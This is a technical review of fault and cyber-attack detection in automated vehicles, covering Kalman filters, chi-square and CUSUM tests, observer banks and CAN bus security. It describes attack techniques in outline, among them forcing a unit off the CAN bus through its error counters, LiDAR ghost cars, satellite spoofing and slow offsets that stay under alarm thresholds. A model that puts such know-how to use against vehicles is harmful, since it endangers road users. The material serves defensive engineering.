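# Detecting faults and cyber-attacks in automated vehicles with estimation filters, fuzzy logic and neural networks

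## What can go wrong in an automated vehicle's sensing and control?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which computers do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The computers use radar and cameras to measure the distance to other cars, wheel sensors to measure speed, and satellite positioning to find the vehicle's location. Some vehicles also receive radio messages from nearby vehicles. Any of these inputs can be wrong because a part has failed or somebody has falsified the data, and the vehicle may then steer or brake based on the error.

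Anomaly detection means noticing an incorrect value in the vehicle's data, ideally before it does harm. Engineers have mostly tried three families of methods, alone or combined. Estimation filters and observers run a mathematical model of the vehicle's motion and compare its predictions with what the sensors measure. Fuzzy logic replaces sharp cut-offs with graded rules, so a gap between vehicles can be "rather short" to some degree. Neural networks learn from recorded data what normal driving looks like. All three address the same problem, which is easiest to see by following one signal through the car.

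### The path of a signal

Suppose a car follows another on a motorway and a controller keeps the gap steady. Many times a second, the sensors produce a measurement. It is noisy and rarely covers everything the controller needs, so a program called an estimator combines it with earlier measurements to estimate the car's state, which is the set of quantities that describe its motion at that moment, such as position, speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning about its vertical axis). The controller compares the estimated state with the target and computes a command, which the actuators (the brakes, motor and steering gear) carry out. The next measurement reflects the car's resulting movement.

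Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how computer-controlled machines cope with disturbances, writes this loop in three lines. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research.)

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)
yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)
uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ)

Here k counts the time steps, x is the true state, u the command, y the measurement, x̂ the estimated state and r the target. The function f is the physics of the vehicle, h is the sensor and π is the control rule, while w and v are the random disturbances to the motion and to the measurement. A fault or an attack can alter any of these functions or signals, or the timing of the signals. A change in road friction alters f. A false object in the data from a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distance) corrupts y. Tampering with the controller's settings alters π, and a congested or hostile network can delay, repeat or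 drop messages between any two stages. Because the path is a loop, an error also feeds back into the stage where it began. If the gap reading is ten metres too long, the controller speeds the vehicle up, and the true gap shrinks while the measured one still seems safe.

Inside the car, most of these signals travel over the controller area network (CAN) bus, a pair of wires that the vehicle's control units share. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 150 papers on the security of the bus, describes how it works. When a control unit broadcasts a message, every other unit can read it. Each message begins with an identifier, and if two units start sending at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. An identifier normally belongs to a single control unit, but the original standard has no way to check who sent a message. CAN has several mechanisms for catching transmission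 errors, as *Security Issues in Controller Area Networks in Automobiles* (2017) points out, but it offers no secure communication, so a forged message can put a false speed on the dashboard or even reach safety-critical systems.

An attacker can use the bus's error handling to disconnect a healthy unit. Each failed transmission adds 8 to a counter in the unit that sent the message, and once the counter passes 255 the unit withdraws from the bus. This keeps a broken unit from disrupting the others' messages. But an attacker who transmits at exactly the same moment as a healthy unit can cause these errors deliberately, and 32 in a row are enough to disconnect it. The attacker first needs access to the bus. Serag and colleagues list remote routes, such as phone apps, Bluetooth, cellular links and wireless dongles in the diagnostics port, and physical ones, such as the port itself during a service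 or wiring behind a bumper or headlight.

False data can also reach a vehicle by radio. In *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (Wang, Masoud and Khojandi, 2019), vehicles communicate through Basic Safety Messages, which give a vehicle's speed, position, acceleration and braking status to others within about 400 metres. Platoons, lines of vehicles that follow one another closely, depend on such messages. A neighbouring car or a roadside transmitter can send false ones and cause needless braking. *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021) deals with false data sent from the roadside, which can affect a car even when all its own sensors are working properly.

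### Faults, attacks and real surprises

An anomaly is a reading, message or command that differs from what normal operation would produce, whatever the cause. A fault is an unintended defect or degradation in a sensor, actuator, wire or program. An attack is deliberate interference with the vehicle's signals, messages or commands.

Other sources define these terms differently. Bulusu counts attacks as one kind of fault. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a catalogue of what goes wrong in cameras, LiDAR and radar, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) extend "fault" to cover fog and rain. They note that ISO 26262, the international standard on failures of vehicle electronics, is stricter. Under the standard, only defects such as a damaged lens or a weakening laser are faults, while bad weather exposes a limit of a working sensor. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in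 *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, put bad weather in its own category, separate from attacks, faulty sensors, and faults elsewhere in the vehicle that a healthy sensor correctly picks up. The narrow definitions are more useful for asking whether a detector can tell an attack from a fault, since that distinction is lost when one term covers both.

A correct reading can also look wrong. When the car ahead brakes hard, its speed drops far below what any model of steady traffic would predict. Wang and colleagues argue that a false alarm in this case can be as dangerous as a missed attack, because if the detector flags the sudden change as false and the vehicle discards the data, the vehicle may not brake in time. They therefore add information about the surrounding traffic to the test, so that the detector can use the leader's movements to account for the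 follower's sudden braking. This helps only if the leader's data are sound, which Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020) assume in their follow-up study, *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Automated Vehicles using an Augmented State Formulation*.

### Five shapes of false reading

Researchers usually test detectors by corrupting recorded or simulated driving data, most often in one of five ways. They rarely wait for real faults or attacks. The causes in the table are examples, and other pairings are possible.

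| Shape | What the vehicle receives | A fault that could produce it | An attack that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single spike | One reading far from its neighbours | A loose wire that breaks contact for an instant | One forged message on the CAN bus |
| Added noise | Readings that scatter more widely for a while | A low battery supply | Random values injected through the diagnostics port |
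| Constant offset | The true value plus a fixed amount | A radar knocked out of alignment | Sound at the resonant frequency of a motion sensor |
| Gradual drift | An error that grows with time | Calibration that shifts as a LiDAR heats up | False satellite signals that move the position a little at a time |
| Missing data | No reading at all | A dead sensor | A flood of traffic that blocks the real messages |

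A fault or an attack can therefore produce the same shape. In the 2020 study, Wang and colleagues note that false messages injected through the CAN bus or the diagnostics port could produce all five shapes.

Suppose a speed sensor gives ten readings a second and drifts, so that its error grows by 0.05 metres per second with each reading. No single step would stand out from ordinary noise, yet after ten seconds the measured speed is wrong by 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres per hour. A spike, by contrast, is obvious but gone by the next reading.

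Experiments tend to leave out missing data. In both of their studies, Wang and colleagues define five shapes but test four, arguing that a missing reading behaves like a spike if the gap is short and like an offset if it is long. The roadside study uses only three: spikes, offsets and drifts. It treats noise as a rapid series of these and leaves missing data to the software that tracks surrounding objects. These simplifications are defensible, but detection rates from such tests are weak evidence of how well a method detects a sensor that has stopped sending data.

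Attacks are named for what the attacker does rather than for the shape that results. In false data injection, the attacker replaces or alters a value on its way to the estimator or controller. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine messages and sends them again later, so they look authentic but describe the past. Spoofing means imitating a trusted source, such as a navigation satellite or another vehicle. Denial of service means stopping genuine data from arriving by flooding a network or jamming a radio channel. The categories overlap, since a spoofed radio message usually carries false data. A replayed stretch of ordinary driving need not show any of the five shapes, so a detector tested only on those shapes may miss it.

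### Scoring a detector

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three tasks that people often confuse. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, isolation is finding which component or signal is affected, and identification is determining the type, severity or cause. For example, a car might detect that one of its inputs is false, isolate the problem to the front radar, and identify it as spoofing. Identification is much harder because symptoms do not map one-to-one to causes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sensor data alone are commonly not enough to find the source.

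Most of the methods in this field start from a residual, the measured value minus the value a model predicts:

residual = yₖ − ŷₖ

If the model predicts 25.0 metres per second and the sensor gives 25.3, the residual is 0.3. Some residual is always present because sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so the designer sets a threshold for the residual (or some other score) above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches smaller errors but also causes more false alarms.

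The false positive rate is the share of normal readings that wrongly raise an alarm. Even a rate that sounds small can make a detector unusable. At ten readings a second, a false positive rate of 1% means a false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 in an hour of normal driving. The true positive rate is the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve. The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC of 0.9 means that a randomly chosen anomalous reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one 90% of the time. The AUC does not set the threshold, so two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly in how often they would give a driver false alarms.

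### How real the danger is

In 2015 security researchers remotely broke into a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and interfered with its driving functions, and Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes that case and a newer study by Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology, who sorted 413 reported vulnerabilities in automotive software from January 2022 to September 2024. External applications had the largest share, 36.2%, ahead of chips and embedded software at 23.5% and telematics units, which log and transmit vehicle data, at 14.8%. The share in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since the previous decade (gHale, 2026, *Cloudy View of Auto’s Weak Spot*). About 45% of the flaws were rated high severity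 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*).

Basu stresses that many of the reported flaws may give no access to driving controls. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The study is good evidence that vehicles have many entry points, but weak evidence about what an attacker could do through them.

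Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL, the successor to CAN that the researchers expect to carry driver-assistance data in future cars. The team confirmed the flaws in commercial hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test bench that mimics a vehicle network. From a single compromised control unit, an attacker could replace genuine messages with forged ones or force another unit off the bus. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than the equivalent attacks on CAN. However, the attacker must already have access to the vehicle's network, and few production vehicles use CAN XL yet.

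The new standard's core rules also keep every known weakness of the old ones. Serag and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that most of CAN's problems come from sharing a single channel or from how vehicles work, and that changing the bus does not remove them. This agreement carries less weight because five of the six CAN XL researchers also worked on the survey. Serag and colleagues still judge CAN "more securable than perceived", with effective defences against altered messages. The gap is in availability, meaning whether messages get through at all, so missing data again get the least attention. Of the 107 papers that proposed defences, 88 mainly protected the integrity of messages and only 5 their availability.

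A false value on the network or in a sensor does harm only if it affects how the vehicle moves. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 121 papers on sensor attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how each error would pass from sensing to control. They start from the premise that an error matters only if it persists through fusion, the step that merges several sensors' data into one picture, and through the modules after it, so fooling one sensor in a laboratory does not show that the attack would cause a crash.

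Zhang and colleagues' worked example is a ghost car, a false vehicle that an attacker creates by firing laser pulses at a LiDAR. Placing the ghost right in front of the victim to make it brake is difficult against modern sensors, especially at distances under five metres. It is more practical to create a moving ghost at medium range and keep it there over many frames. The tracking software fills in the frames where the ghost disappears, the prediction software extends its path until it crosses the victim's, and the planner brakes hard for a collision that will not happen. Zhang and colleagues think existing equipment could do this, provided the ghost also survives the merging of LiDAR and camera data. They found 12 such overlooked routes and supported several with proof-of-concept experiments. The others rely on the judgement of two specialists, who drew the error paths by hand and reconciled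 their versions. The analysis therefore shows which routes are plausible, but not how often an attack along them would work.

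## How does a Kalman filter detect a false sensor reading?

A Kalman filter predicts the vehicle's state from a model of its motion, corrects the prediction with each new measurement, and tracks the uncertainty of the result. A detector uses the prediction to calculate what a sensor should read, then computes the residual, the difference between that value and the actual reading. The filter's uncertainty estimate indicates how large the residual gets when nothing is wrong, which lets the designer set a threshold. Engineers commonly use a Kalman filter to combine sensor data anyway, so detection adds only a little computation.

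### Prediction and correction

The basic filter assumes a linear model, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus random noise. Each cycle starts with a prediction:

x̂ₖ⁻ = F x̂ₖ₋₁ + B uₖ₋₁
Pₖ⁻ = F Pₖ₋₁ Fᵀ + Q

x̂ₖ₋₁ is the estimate from the previous cycle, and uₖ₋₁ is the command. The raised minus sign marks values that the filter computes before the new measurement arrives. The matrix F describes how the state changes without a command (a moving car's position changes with its speed), and B describes what the command adds. P is the covariance of the estimate, which holds the variance of the error in each estimated quantity and how much those errors vary together. Q is the covariance of the process noise, which is the gusts, bumps and other disturbances that the model leaves out. The superscript ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

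Then the measurement yₖ arrives, and the filter compares and corrects:

eₖ = yₖ − H x̂ₖ⁻
Sₖ = H Pₖ⁻ Hᵀ + R
Kₖ = Pₖ⁻ Hᵀ Sₖ⁻¹
x̂ₖ = x̂ₖ⁻ + Kₖ eₖ
Pₖ = Pₖ⁻ − Kₖ H Pₖ⁻

H converts a state into the reading the sensor should give, and R is the covariance of the sensor's noise. The residual is eₖ, and Sₖ is its expected variance, which combines the prediction's uncertainty with the sensor's noise. The gain Kₖ sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.

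Suppose the filter tracks only a car's speed, so that every matrix is a single number and H is 1. It predicts 20.0 metres per second with a variance of 0.09, and the speed sensor's noise has a variance of 0.16. The residual's variance is then 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. If the sensor reads 20.8, the residual is 0.8 and the gain is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so the estimate moves 36% of the way to the reading and ends up at 20.29. The estimate's variance falls to about 0.058.

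### The chi-square test

The usual alarm rule divides the squared residual by its expected variance:

dₖ = eₖᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ eₖ

With one measurement, the score dₖ is e²/S. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian with zero mean, dₖ follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements. The designer chooses a false positive rate and gets the threshold from that distribution, as *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes for one measurement. With one measurement and a 1% rate, the threshold is 6.63.

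In the example, a reading of 20.8 has a residual of 0.8, scores 0.64/0.25 = 2.56 and passes. A reading of 21.5 has a residual of 1.5, scores 2.25/0.25 = 9.0 and fails. Any reading within about 1.29 metres per second of the prediction passes, even if it is false.

The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how common faults are, as well as on the threshold. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) sets thresholds at one, two and three times the residual's standard deviation and equates them with fault probabilities above 68%, 95% and 99.7%. But the 95% is the approximate chance that a residual stays within the middle threshold when there is no fault, so about 4.6% of fault-free readings will exceed it. If one reading in 10,000 is false and the detector catches it, the others will produce about 460 false alarms, so any given alarm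 has roughly a 0.2% chance of being real.

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several failures in a row. The multi-robot detector labels a data stream "suspect" after a set number of consecutive failures and "fault" after a larger number. If the noise in successive readings is independent, a test that normal readings fail 1% of the time will fail three times in a row by chance once in a million triples, or about once every 28 hours at ten readings a second. The drawback is that a single spike never triggers the alarm.

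If false readings persist, the detector can eventually accept one. Both detectors that Wang and colleagues built discard a reading that fails the test and continue from the prediction alone. Without a correction, the uncertainty P grows by Q at every step, and the test becomes more lenient. Let Q be 0.0324, the value that keeps the gain in the example steady at 0.36, and let the sensor stick at 21.5 while the car continues at 20.0. The first four scores are 9.0, 7.97, 7.15 and 6.48. The fourth reading passes, and the estimate jumps by 0.8 metres per second. A safer design does not treat one pass after a run of failures as a recovery. When P exceeds a limit, the multi-robot detector stops declaring new faults and marks the stream as temporarily uninformative.

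### Small errors that last

A sensor that always reads a little high can pass every individual test. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up residuals so that small errors eventually count. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, a study of attack detection on a drone and a small car, use this form:

Cₖ₊₁ = max(0, Cₖ + |eₖ| − b)

C starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold. The allowance b must be larger than the typical residual in normal operation, so that noise alone tends to bring the sum back to zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average size of a healthy residual is 0.40, so b can be set to 0.5, with an alarm threshold of 3. If an offset holds the residual at 0.8, every reading scores 2.56 and passes the chi-square test. But the sum grows by 0.3 with each reading and crosses 3 at the eleventh, just over a second after the offset began.

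*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, recommends a similar check, a moving average of each sensor's chi-square score. The score averages 1 for a single healthy measurement, so a long run averaging 2.56 would stand out even if no individual score did. CUSUM has the advantage of not using a fixed window. Quinonez and colleagues argue that a detector that restarts after each window is slow to catch weak attacks and may miss them, because each restart discards the evidence gathered so far.

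Both methods depend on the residual staying large, but the filter shrinks it by moving the estimate towards each measurement, even a false one. If the speed sensor in the example is the only one, and the model assumes that speed stays constant, an offset of 0.8 gives residuals of 0.80, 0.51, 0.33, 0.21 and so on, each 64% of the last. By the sixth reading, the residual is under 0.1 and the estimated speed is more than 0.7 too high. The CUSUM total peaks just above 0.3 and then falls without triggering an alarm.

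A gradual drift is even harder to detect. In the earlier example, the sensor's error grew by 0.05 metres per second with each reading. With a gain of 0.36, the residual levels off at 0.05/0.36, or about 0.14 metres per second, which gives a score of 0.08. After ten seconds, the filter's estimate is wrong by nearly as much as the sensor.

Other information about the same quantity limits how far the estimate follows a false reading. With a second, equally accurate speed sensor that is still correct, the estimate would settle halfway between the two readings, and each sensor would show a lasting residual of 0.4. The fault would then remain detectable, but the residuals alone would not be enough to identify the wrong sensor. A model that includes the throttle and brake commands also limits the error to some degree, because it predicts how the speed should have changed.

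A lower gain makes the filter slower to follow the sensor measurements. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) uses a low gain to check the accelerations that vehicles in a platoon report by radio. The on-board sensors usually measure speed well enough that the car does not need the filter's estimate. The designer can therefore fix the gain at a low value, so that the predicted speed depends mostly on the reported accelerations and departs from the measured speed if those reports are false. The designer still has to choose the gain and the alarm threshold to balance quick reaction against false detections.

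### Models that are not linear

A car's motion is not linear. The model that Quinonez and colleagues use for their small car treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one, like a bicycle:

ẋ = v cos(ψ + β)
ẏ = v sin(ψ + β)
ψ̇ = (v / lᵣ) sin β
v̇ = a

In these equations, x and y are the car's position, v is its speed, ψ is the direction it points, and a is the acceleration command. A dot means the rate of change. β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, and it follows from the steering angle. lᵣ is the distance from the centre of gravity to the rear axle. No fixed matrix F can reproduce the sines and cosines in these equations.

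The extended Kalman filter predicts the state with the full equations. To update the covariance, it replaces F and H with Jacobians, matrices of partial derivatives that give the model's slopes at the current estimate. This works well as long as the model is nearly linear over the range of states that the uncertainty covers. The unscented Kalman filter passes a few sample points spread around the estimate through the full equations and computes the new mean and covariance from the results, so it needs no Jacobians.

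The difference between extended and unscented filters matters when the uncertainty is large. For example, tracking software that has just picked up a car crossing a junction at 10 metres per second might know its heading only to within a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees. An extended filter predicts that the car will move 10 metres forward in the next second. The average is actually 9.56 metres, which an unscented filter with three sample points predicts, because a heading error to either side shortens the forward distance. The extended filter's 44-centimetre error would appear in the residual and could set off an alarm even though every sensor is working. The two filters would hardly differ for a car that tracks its own heading to within a degree or two, and the vehicle studies below all use the extended filter.

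### What happens when the noise levels are wrong

The chi-square threshold is correct only if Q and R are correct. Suppose the sensor in the example has a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of the 0.4 on its data sheet. The alarm still sounds at 1.29 metres per second, but the residual's true variance is now at least 0.73, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 13%. If the sensor is less noisy than the designer assumed, false alarms nearly stop, but the threshold is higher than necessary and the detector misses errors it could have caught.

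In principle, an engineer can detect the mistake from the average score. It should equal the number of measurements, so a higher average means that the filter understates the uncertainty and a lower one that it overstates it. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that this check can mislead if the filter discards readings that fail the test. Discarding them removes the largest scores, so the average of the rest is too low even when every setting is right. With one measurement, the expected average drops from 1 to about 0.92 for a 1% test and to 0.76 for a 5% test. An engineer using only the accepted readings would conclude that the noise settings were too high, and lowering them would make a correctly tuned detector too sensitive.

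Sensor noise also changes with weather, temperature and age, and Q is hard to measure at all. *Indoor Localization for an Autonomous Model Car* (2023) describes it as essentially a setting that engineers tune until the filter performs well. An adaptive filter estimates both levels while driving. In their 2019 study Wang and colleagues did this from the last M readings, and for a single directly measured quantity their formulas reduce to:

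R̂ = Σ λᵢ (μᵢ² + Pᵢ)
Q̂ = Σ λᵢ (Kᵢ eᵢ)²

The weights λᵢ add up to 1, and μ is the gap between measurement and estimate that remains after the correction. In the speed example, a healthy sensor has an average μ² of 0.102 and a P of 0.058, which add up to the correct R of 0.16. Giving older readings more weight makes the estimates steadier but slower to reflect a real change.

Adapting the filter's noise levels can make false readings harder to detect. When a sensor starts to misbehave, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests raising its R, so that the filter gives the sensor less weight. Suppose R rises from 0.16 to 1.0. A reading of 21.5 then moves the estimate by only 0.12 instead of 0.54, which protects the car. But the reading's score also falls from 9.0 to about 2.1, so it no longer raises an alarm. An attacker who adds noise gradually could widen the alarm limits in the same way. One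 remedy would be to calculate the alarm score with fixed noise levels and use the adapted levels only for the state estimate.

### A car that hears from its leader late

Wrong noise levels change the residual's spread, and a wrong model can also shift its mean away from zero, which the chi-square test assumes. If residuals from fault-free readings in the speed example averaged 0.5 instead of zero, the 1% test would raise false alarms on nearly 6% of those readings, while errors in the opposite direction would have to be larger to trigger it.

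Wang and colleagues added the leading car's movements to the filter using the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver or cruise control adjusts speed to the car ahead. In the 2019 experiments with no delay, the leader's data raised the chi-square test's AUC from 0.73 to 0.92 for the smallest anomalies. But in practice the follower reacts to its leader after a delay, so the filter had to compute the follower's change of position from an old speed, ignoring any speed gained or lost since. At a steady acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a delay of 1.5 seconds makes that speed 1.5 metres per second too low.

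The 2019 study dealt with the shifted residuals by replacing the chi-square test with a learned boundary. In 2020, Wang and colleagues kept the test but used an augmented filter, which adds the missing change in speed to the state alongside position and speed. The filter estimates this change by assuming that it varies slowly.

The test used one car's recorded speed from a large connected-vehicle trial in Michigan as the leader's speed. It added spikes, noise, offsets and drifts to the follower's position and speed readings at a 5% anomaly rate, with no anomaly longer than 20 readings. The results are averages over 20 random runs. The delay varied randomly around each of the three values in the table. Each cell gives the AUC of the ordinary extended filter, then that of the augmented one.

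| Anomaly size setting | No average delay | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest) | 0.984, 0.983 | 0.931, 0.945 | 0.855, 0.902 |
| 0.5 | 0.972, 0.969 | 0.917, 0.928 | 0.799, 0.844 |
| 0.1 (smallest) | 0.871, 0.867 | 0.718, 0.759 | 0.576, 0.731 |

The extra unknown helps when there is a delay to compensate for and does slight harm when there is none. The residuals without any anomalies show why. At a delay of 1.5 seconds, adding the unknown shrank the average position residual from −0.436 to −0.097 but increased the average speed residual from 0.062 to 0.095, so the correction is partial. Even with the extra unknown, the AUC for small anomalies is a poor 0.731.

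Wang and colleagues simulated the follower in this test with the same Intelligent Driver Model that the filter uses for its predictions, so apart from the delay and some added noise, the filter had an almost perfect model of the car it was checking. A real car would fit the model less well. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. With the same recorded speed, the 2019 study's adaptive filter and chi-square test reached 0.92 for anomalies of size 0.1 at a 1.5-second delay, far above either figure from 2020. The later study made the delay random and did not adapt the noise levels, and the published results do not separate the effects of these two changes.

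Adding unknowns to the filter carries a further risk. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends adding a sensor's bias as an unknown so that the filter can estimate and remove it. But the filter may also treat an attacker's offset as bias, which shrinks the residual that should have raised the alarm.

### Checking what the roadside reports

A car can check data from roadside equipment against its own sensor readings. *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* simulates a car approaching a junction where a roadside camera reports the position, heading and speed of a pedestrian or cyclist. The car's radar, LiDAR and camera observe the same person. An extended Kalman filter merges all four sources into one track and computes a residual for each. Nobody knows what the person will do next, so the model assumes constant acceleration and a constant rate of turn.

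The alarm rule here is simpler than the chi-square test. It averages the squared residual over 30 time steps and compares the result with a limit that does not change with the filter's uncertainty. The researchers found the limits by trial, settling on 0.18 for positions and 0.7 for speeds. For positions in metres, the limit corresponds to a steady residual of about 0.42 metres, while an error lasting a single step would have to reach about 2.3 metres to raise an alarm. After an alarm, the filter ignores the affected quantity but keeps computing its residual so that it can use the source again once the error ends.

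The researchers injected 50 errors into the roadside data: 10 spikes of 0.1 to 10 metres, 20 offsets of 0.1 to 3 metres, and 20 drifts of 0.1 to 3 metres per second. The offsets and drifts lasted 0.25 to 2.5 seconds. The detector caught 72% of the errors and missed those that were too small or too brief for the limits. In 6% of the tests, it also raised an alarm about a sensor that was working properly. That 6% is a share of test runs, not of normal readings, so it is a poor guide to how often the detector would raise a false alarm in ordinary driving.

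Those false alarms came from the largest errors. The false position pulls the shared estimate towards it before the average crosses its limit, and the correct sensors then disagree with the estimate. When the researchers removed the radar and LiDAR, leaving one correct source to compare with the roadside unit, detection fell only to 68%, but false alarms rose from 3 of the 50 tests to 11 (22%). The numbers are small, but the increase is what we would expect from the two-sensor example.

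The detector in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) runs several estimators side by side, so a false reading cannot contaminate every estimate as long as at least one sensor is sound. Each estimator uses a different choice of reference sensors and tests the remaining sensors against them, and the detector adopts the estimator that best fits the data. In 20 experiments on a small wheeled robot with three sensors, the average rates of false alarms and misses were both below 1%, and the average delay was within 0.4 seconds. These were physical tests, but a slow indoor robot is a much easier case than a car in traffic.

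### An extended filter with CUSUM

Quinonez and colleagues improved both the model and the alarm rule in SAVIOR. They started with the known equations of motion, estimated unknown constants such as the drone's mass and drag from recorded runs, and applied a separate CUSUM to each sensor's residuals from the extended Kalman filter. They argue that a physics-based model is better than a neural network because it cannot include motions the vehicle cannot make, and because each alarm can be traced to a particular physical quantity.

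The test car was a model rally car that used a camera to follow a line on the floor. An attack program replaced the camera images so that the line appeared half a metre from its true position. The car began to steer away, and the alarm sounded 0.1 seconds after the attack started. In another example, the detector flagged a false satellite position on a drone after 0.2 seconds. Both attacks introduced sudden offsets, which any residual test is well suited to detect.

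A comparison with an earlier detector, which used a linear model and added up squared errors over three-second windows, is more informative. When the researchers falsified a drone's gyroscope readings, SAVIOR detected almost every attack with a false positive rate below 2%, while the older detector had a rate of about 40% at the same level of detection. SAVIOR had a similar advantage on the car. Because it changed both the model and the alarm rule, these results do not show how much the new rule, CUSUM, contributed. In separate flights, the linear filter predicted the drone's position and tilt less accurately than SAVIOR's filter, so at least part of the gain came from the model.

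In simulation, the detector raised false alarms when gusts pushed the drone with a force that its model did not include, until Quinonez and colleagues added wind-sensor data to the equations. A road car would have the same problem with a steep hill or a patch of ice if its model left them out. The detector used little processor time, about 5% on the drone and 2% on the car. Quinonez and colleagues also tested attacks designed to stay just below the alarm threshold, which are a problem for every detector of this kind.

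*GPS-IDS* (2024) compared its detector with an older method, an extended Kalman filter that combined satellite positions with motion-sensor readings. On a test vehicle, the filter detected false satellite signals, but more slowly than the study's detector, which models how a car behaves when it navigates by satellite.

### A newer test with filters alone

Researchers still work on detectors that use no learned component. *A Two-Stage Extended Kalman Filter-Based Approach Against FDI Cyber-Attack* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of the filter following a false signal; FDI stands for false data injection. The first stage estimates the car's motion from a detailed model with four wheels and realistic tyre forces. The second stage estimates the size of any offset an attacker has added to each measurement, and the first stage uses this result to keep the offset from distorting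 its motion estimate.

In simulation, a car was driving straight at 50 kilometres per hour when an attack added 4 metres per second to its measured speed. The filter's estimate of this offset rose at once and settled at the true value within about a second, and its speed estimate returned to the correct value after a small bump. During that second, the filter also falsely reported attacks on the acceleration sensors, because a sudden jump in speed resembles a burst of acceleration. An offset of 2 metres per second squared in the acceleration reading caused no such false reports.

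An offset of 4 metres per second is easy to detect because it is more than a quarter of the car's speed. In the speed example it would score 64 against a threshold of 6.63, so a plain chi-square test would catch it on the first reading. The more useful result is the estimate of the offset's size, which lets the car continue with a corrected speed. This estimate assumes that the offset stays nearly constant, but an attacker has no reason to keep it constant.

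## How do observers locate and estimate a false signal?

A single residual can show that a measurement and a model disagree, but not where the error is. In the roadside tests, one false position distorted the shared estimate so much that working sensors triggered alarms. To locate an error, a designer needs several residuals that respond to different sensors.

Most methods for this use observers. An observer is a model that runs alongside the vehicle and takes corrections from its measurements:

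x̂ₖ₊₁ = F x̂ₖ + B uₖ + L (yₖ − H x̂ₖ)

The symbols mean the same as in the Kalman filter, except that L is a gain the designer usually fixes in advance. A Kalman filter is an observer that computes its gain from the noise levels. Researchers who study observers often assume that noise never exceeds some limit, rather than that it is Gaussian, which lets them prove worst-case guarantees.

### Leaving out one sensor at a time

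Suppose a car travelling at 20.0 metres per second measures its speed with three sensors. The wheel sensors give 20.1, the satellite receiver gives 19.9, and a faulty ground radar gives 23.0. An observer that assumes constant speed and weights the three readings equally settles at 21.0, with residuals of −0.9, −1.1 and 2.0. All three residuals exceed a threshold of 0.3 in magnitude, so all three sensors look faulty.

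Choosing the sensor with the largest residual would identify the false signal here, but only because the weights are equal. If the observer gives the radar 80% of the weight because it is normally the most accurate, the estimate settles at 22.4. The radar then has the smallest residual, 0.6, while the two correct sensors have residuals of more than 2.

A bank of observers avoids this problem. Each of three observers leaves out one sensor, and its estimate settles midway between the readings of the other two, so its residuals are half the gap between them. The observer without the radar has residuals of 0.1, while the other two have residuals of about 1.5, which indicates that the radar is the faulty sensor.

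| False readings | Observer without wheel sensors | Observer without satellite | Observer without radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| Wheel sensors | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm |
| Satellite | Alarm | Quiet | Alarm |
| Radar | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet |
| Wheel sensors and satellite, different errors | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Wheel sensors and satellite, same error | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet |

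The last row has the same pattern as a false radar signal. An attacker who shifts the readings of two of the three sensors by the same amount makes the correct one appear false.

*A Multi-Observer Based Estimation Framework for Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2019) runs each observer on a different subset of sensors, calculates the difference between every pair of estimates, and selects the observers whose estimates differ least. To isolate the attacked sensors more reliably, it collects evidence over several time steps.

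Both approaches need enough sensors for each subset to determine the state, so a car that gets its position only from satellites cannot check that position by leaving the satellites out. The bank can also become large. If any 4 of 10 sensors may be false, there are 210 groups of six to consider.

### Why fewer than half may be false

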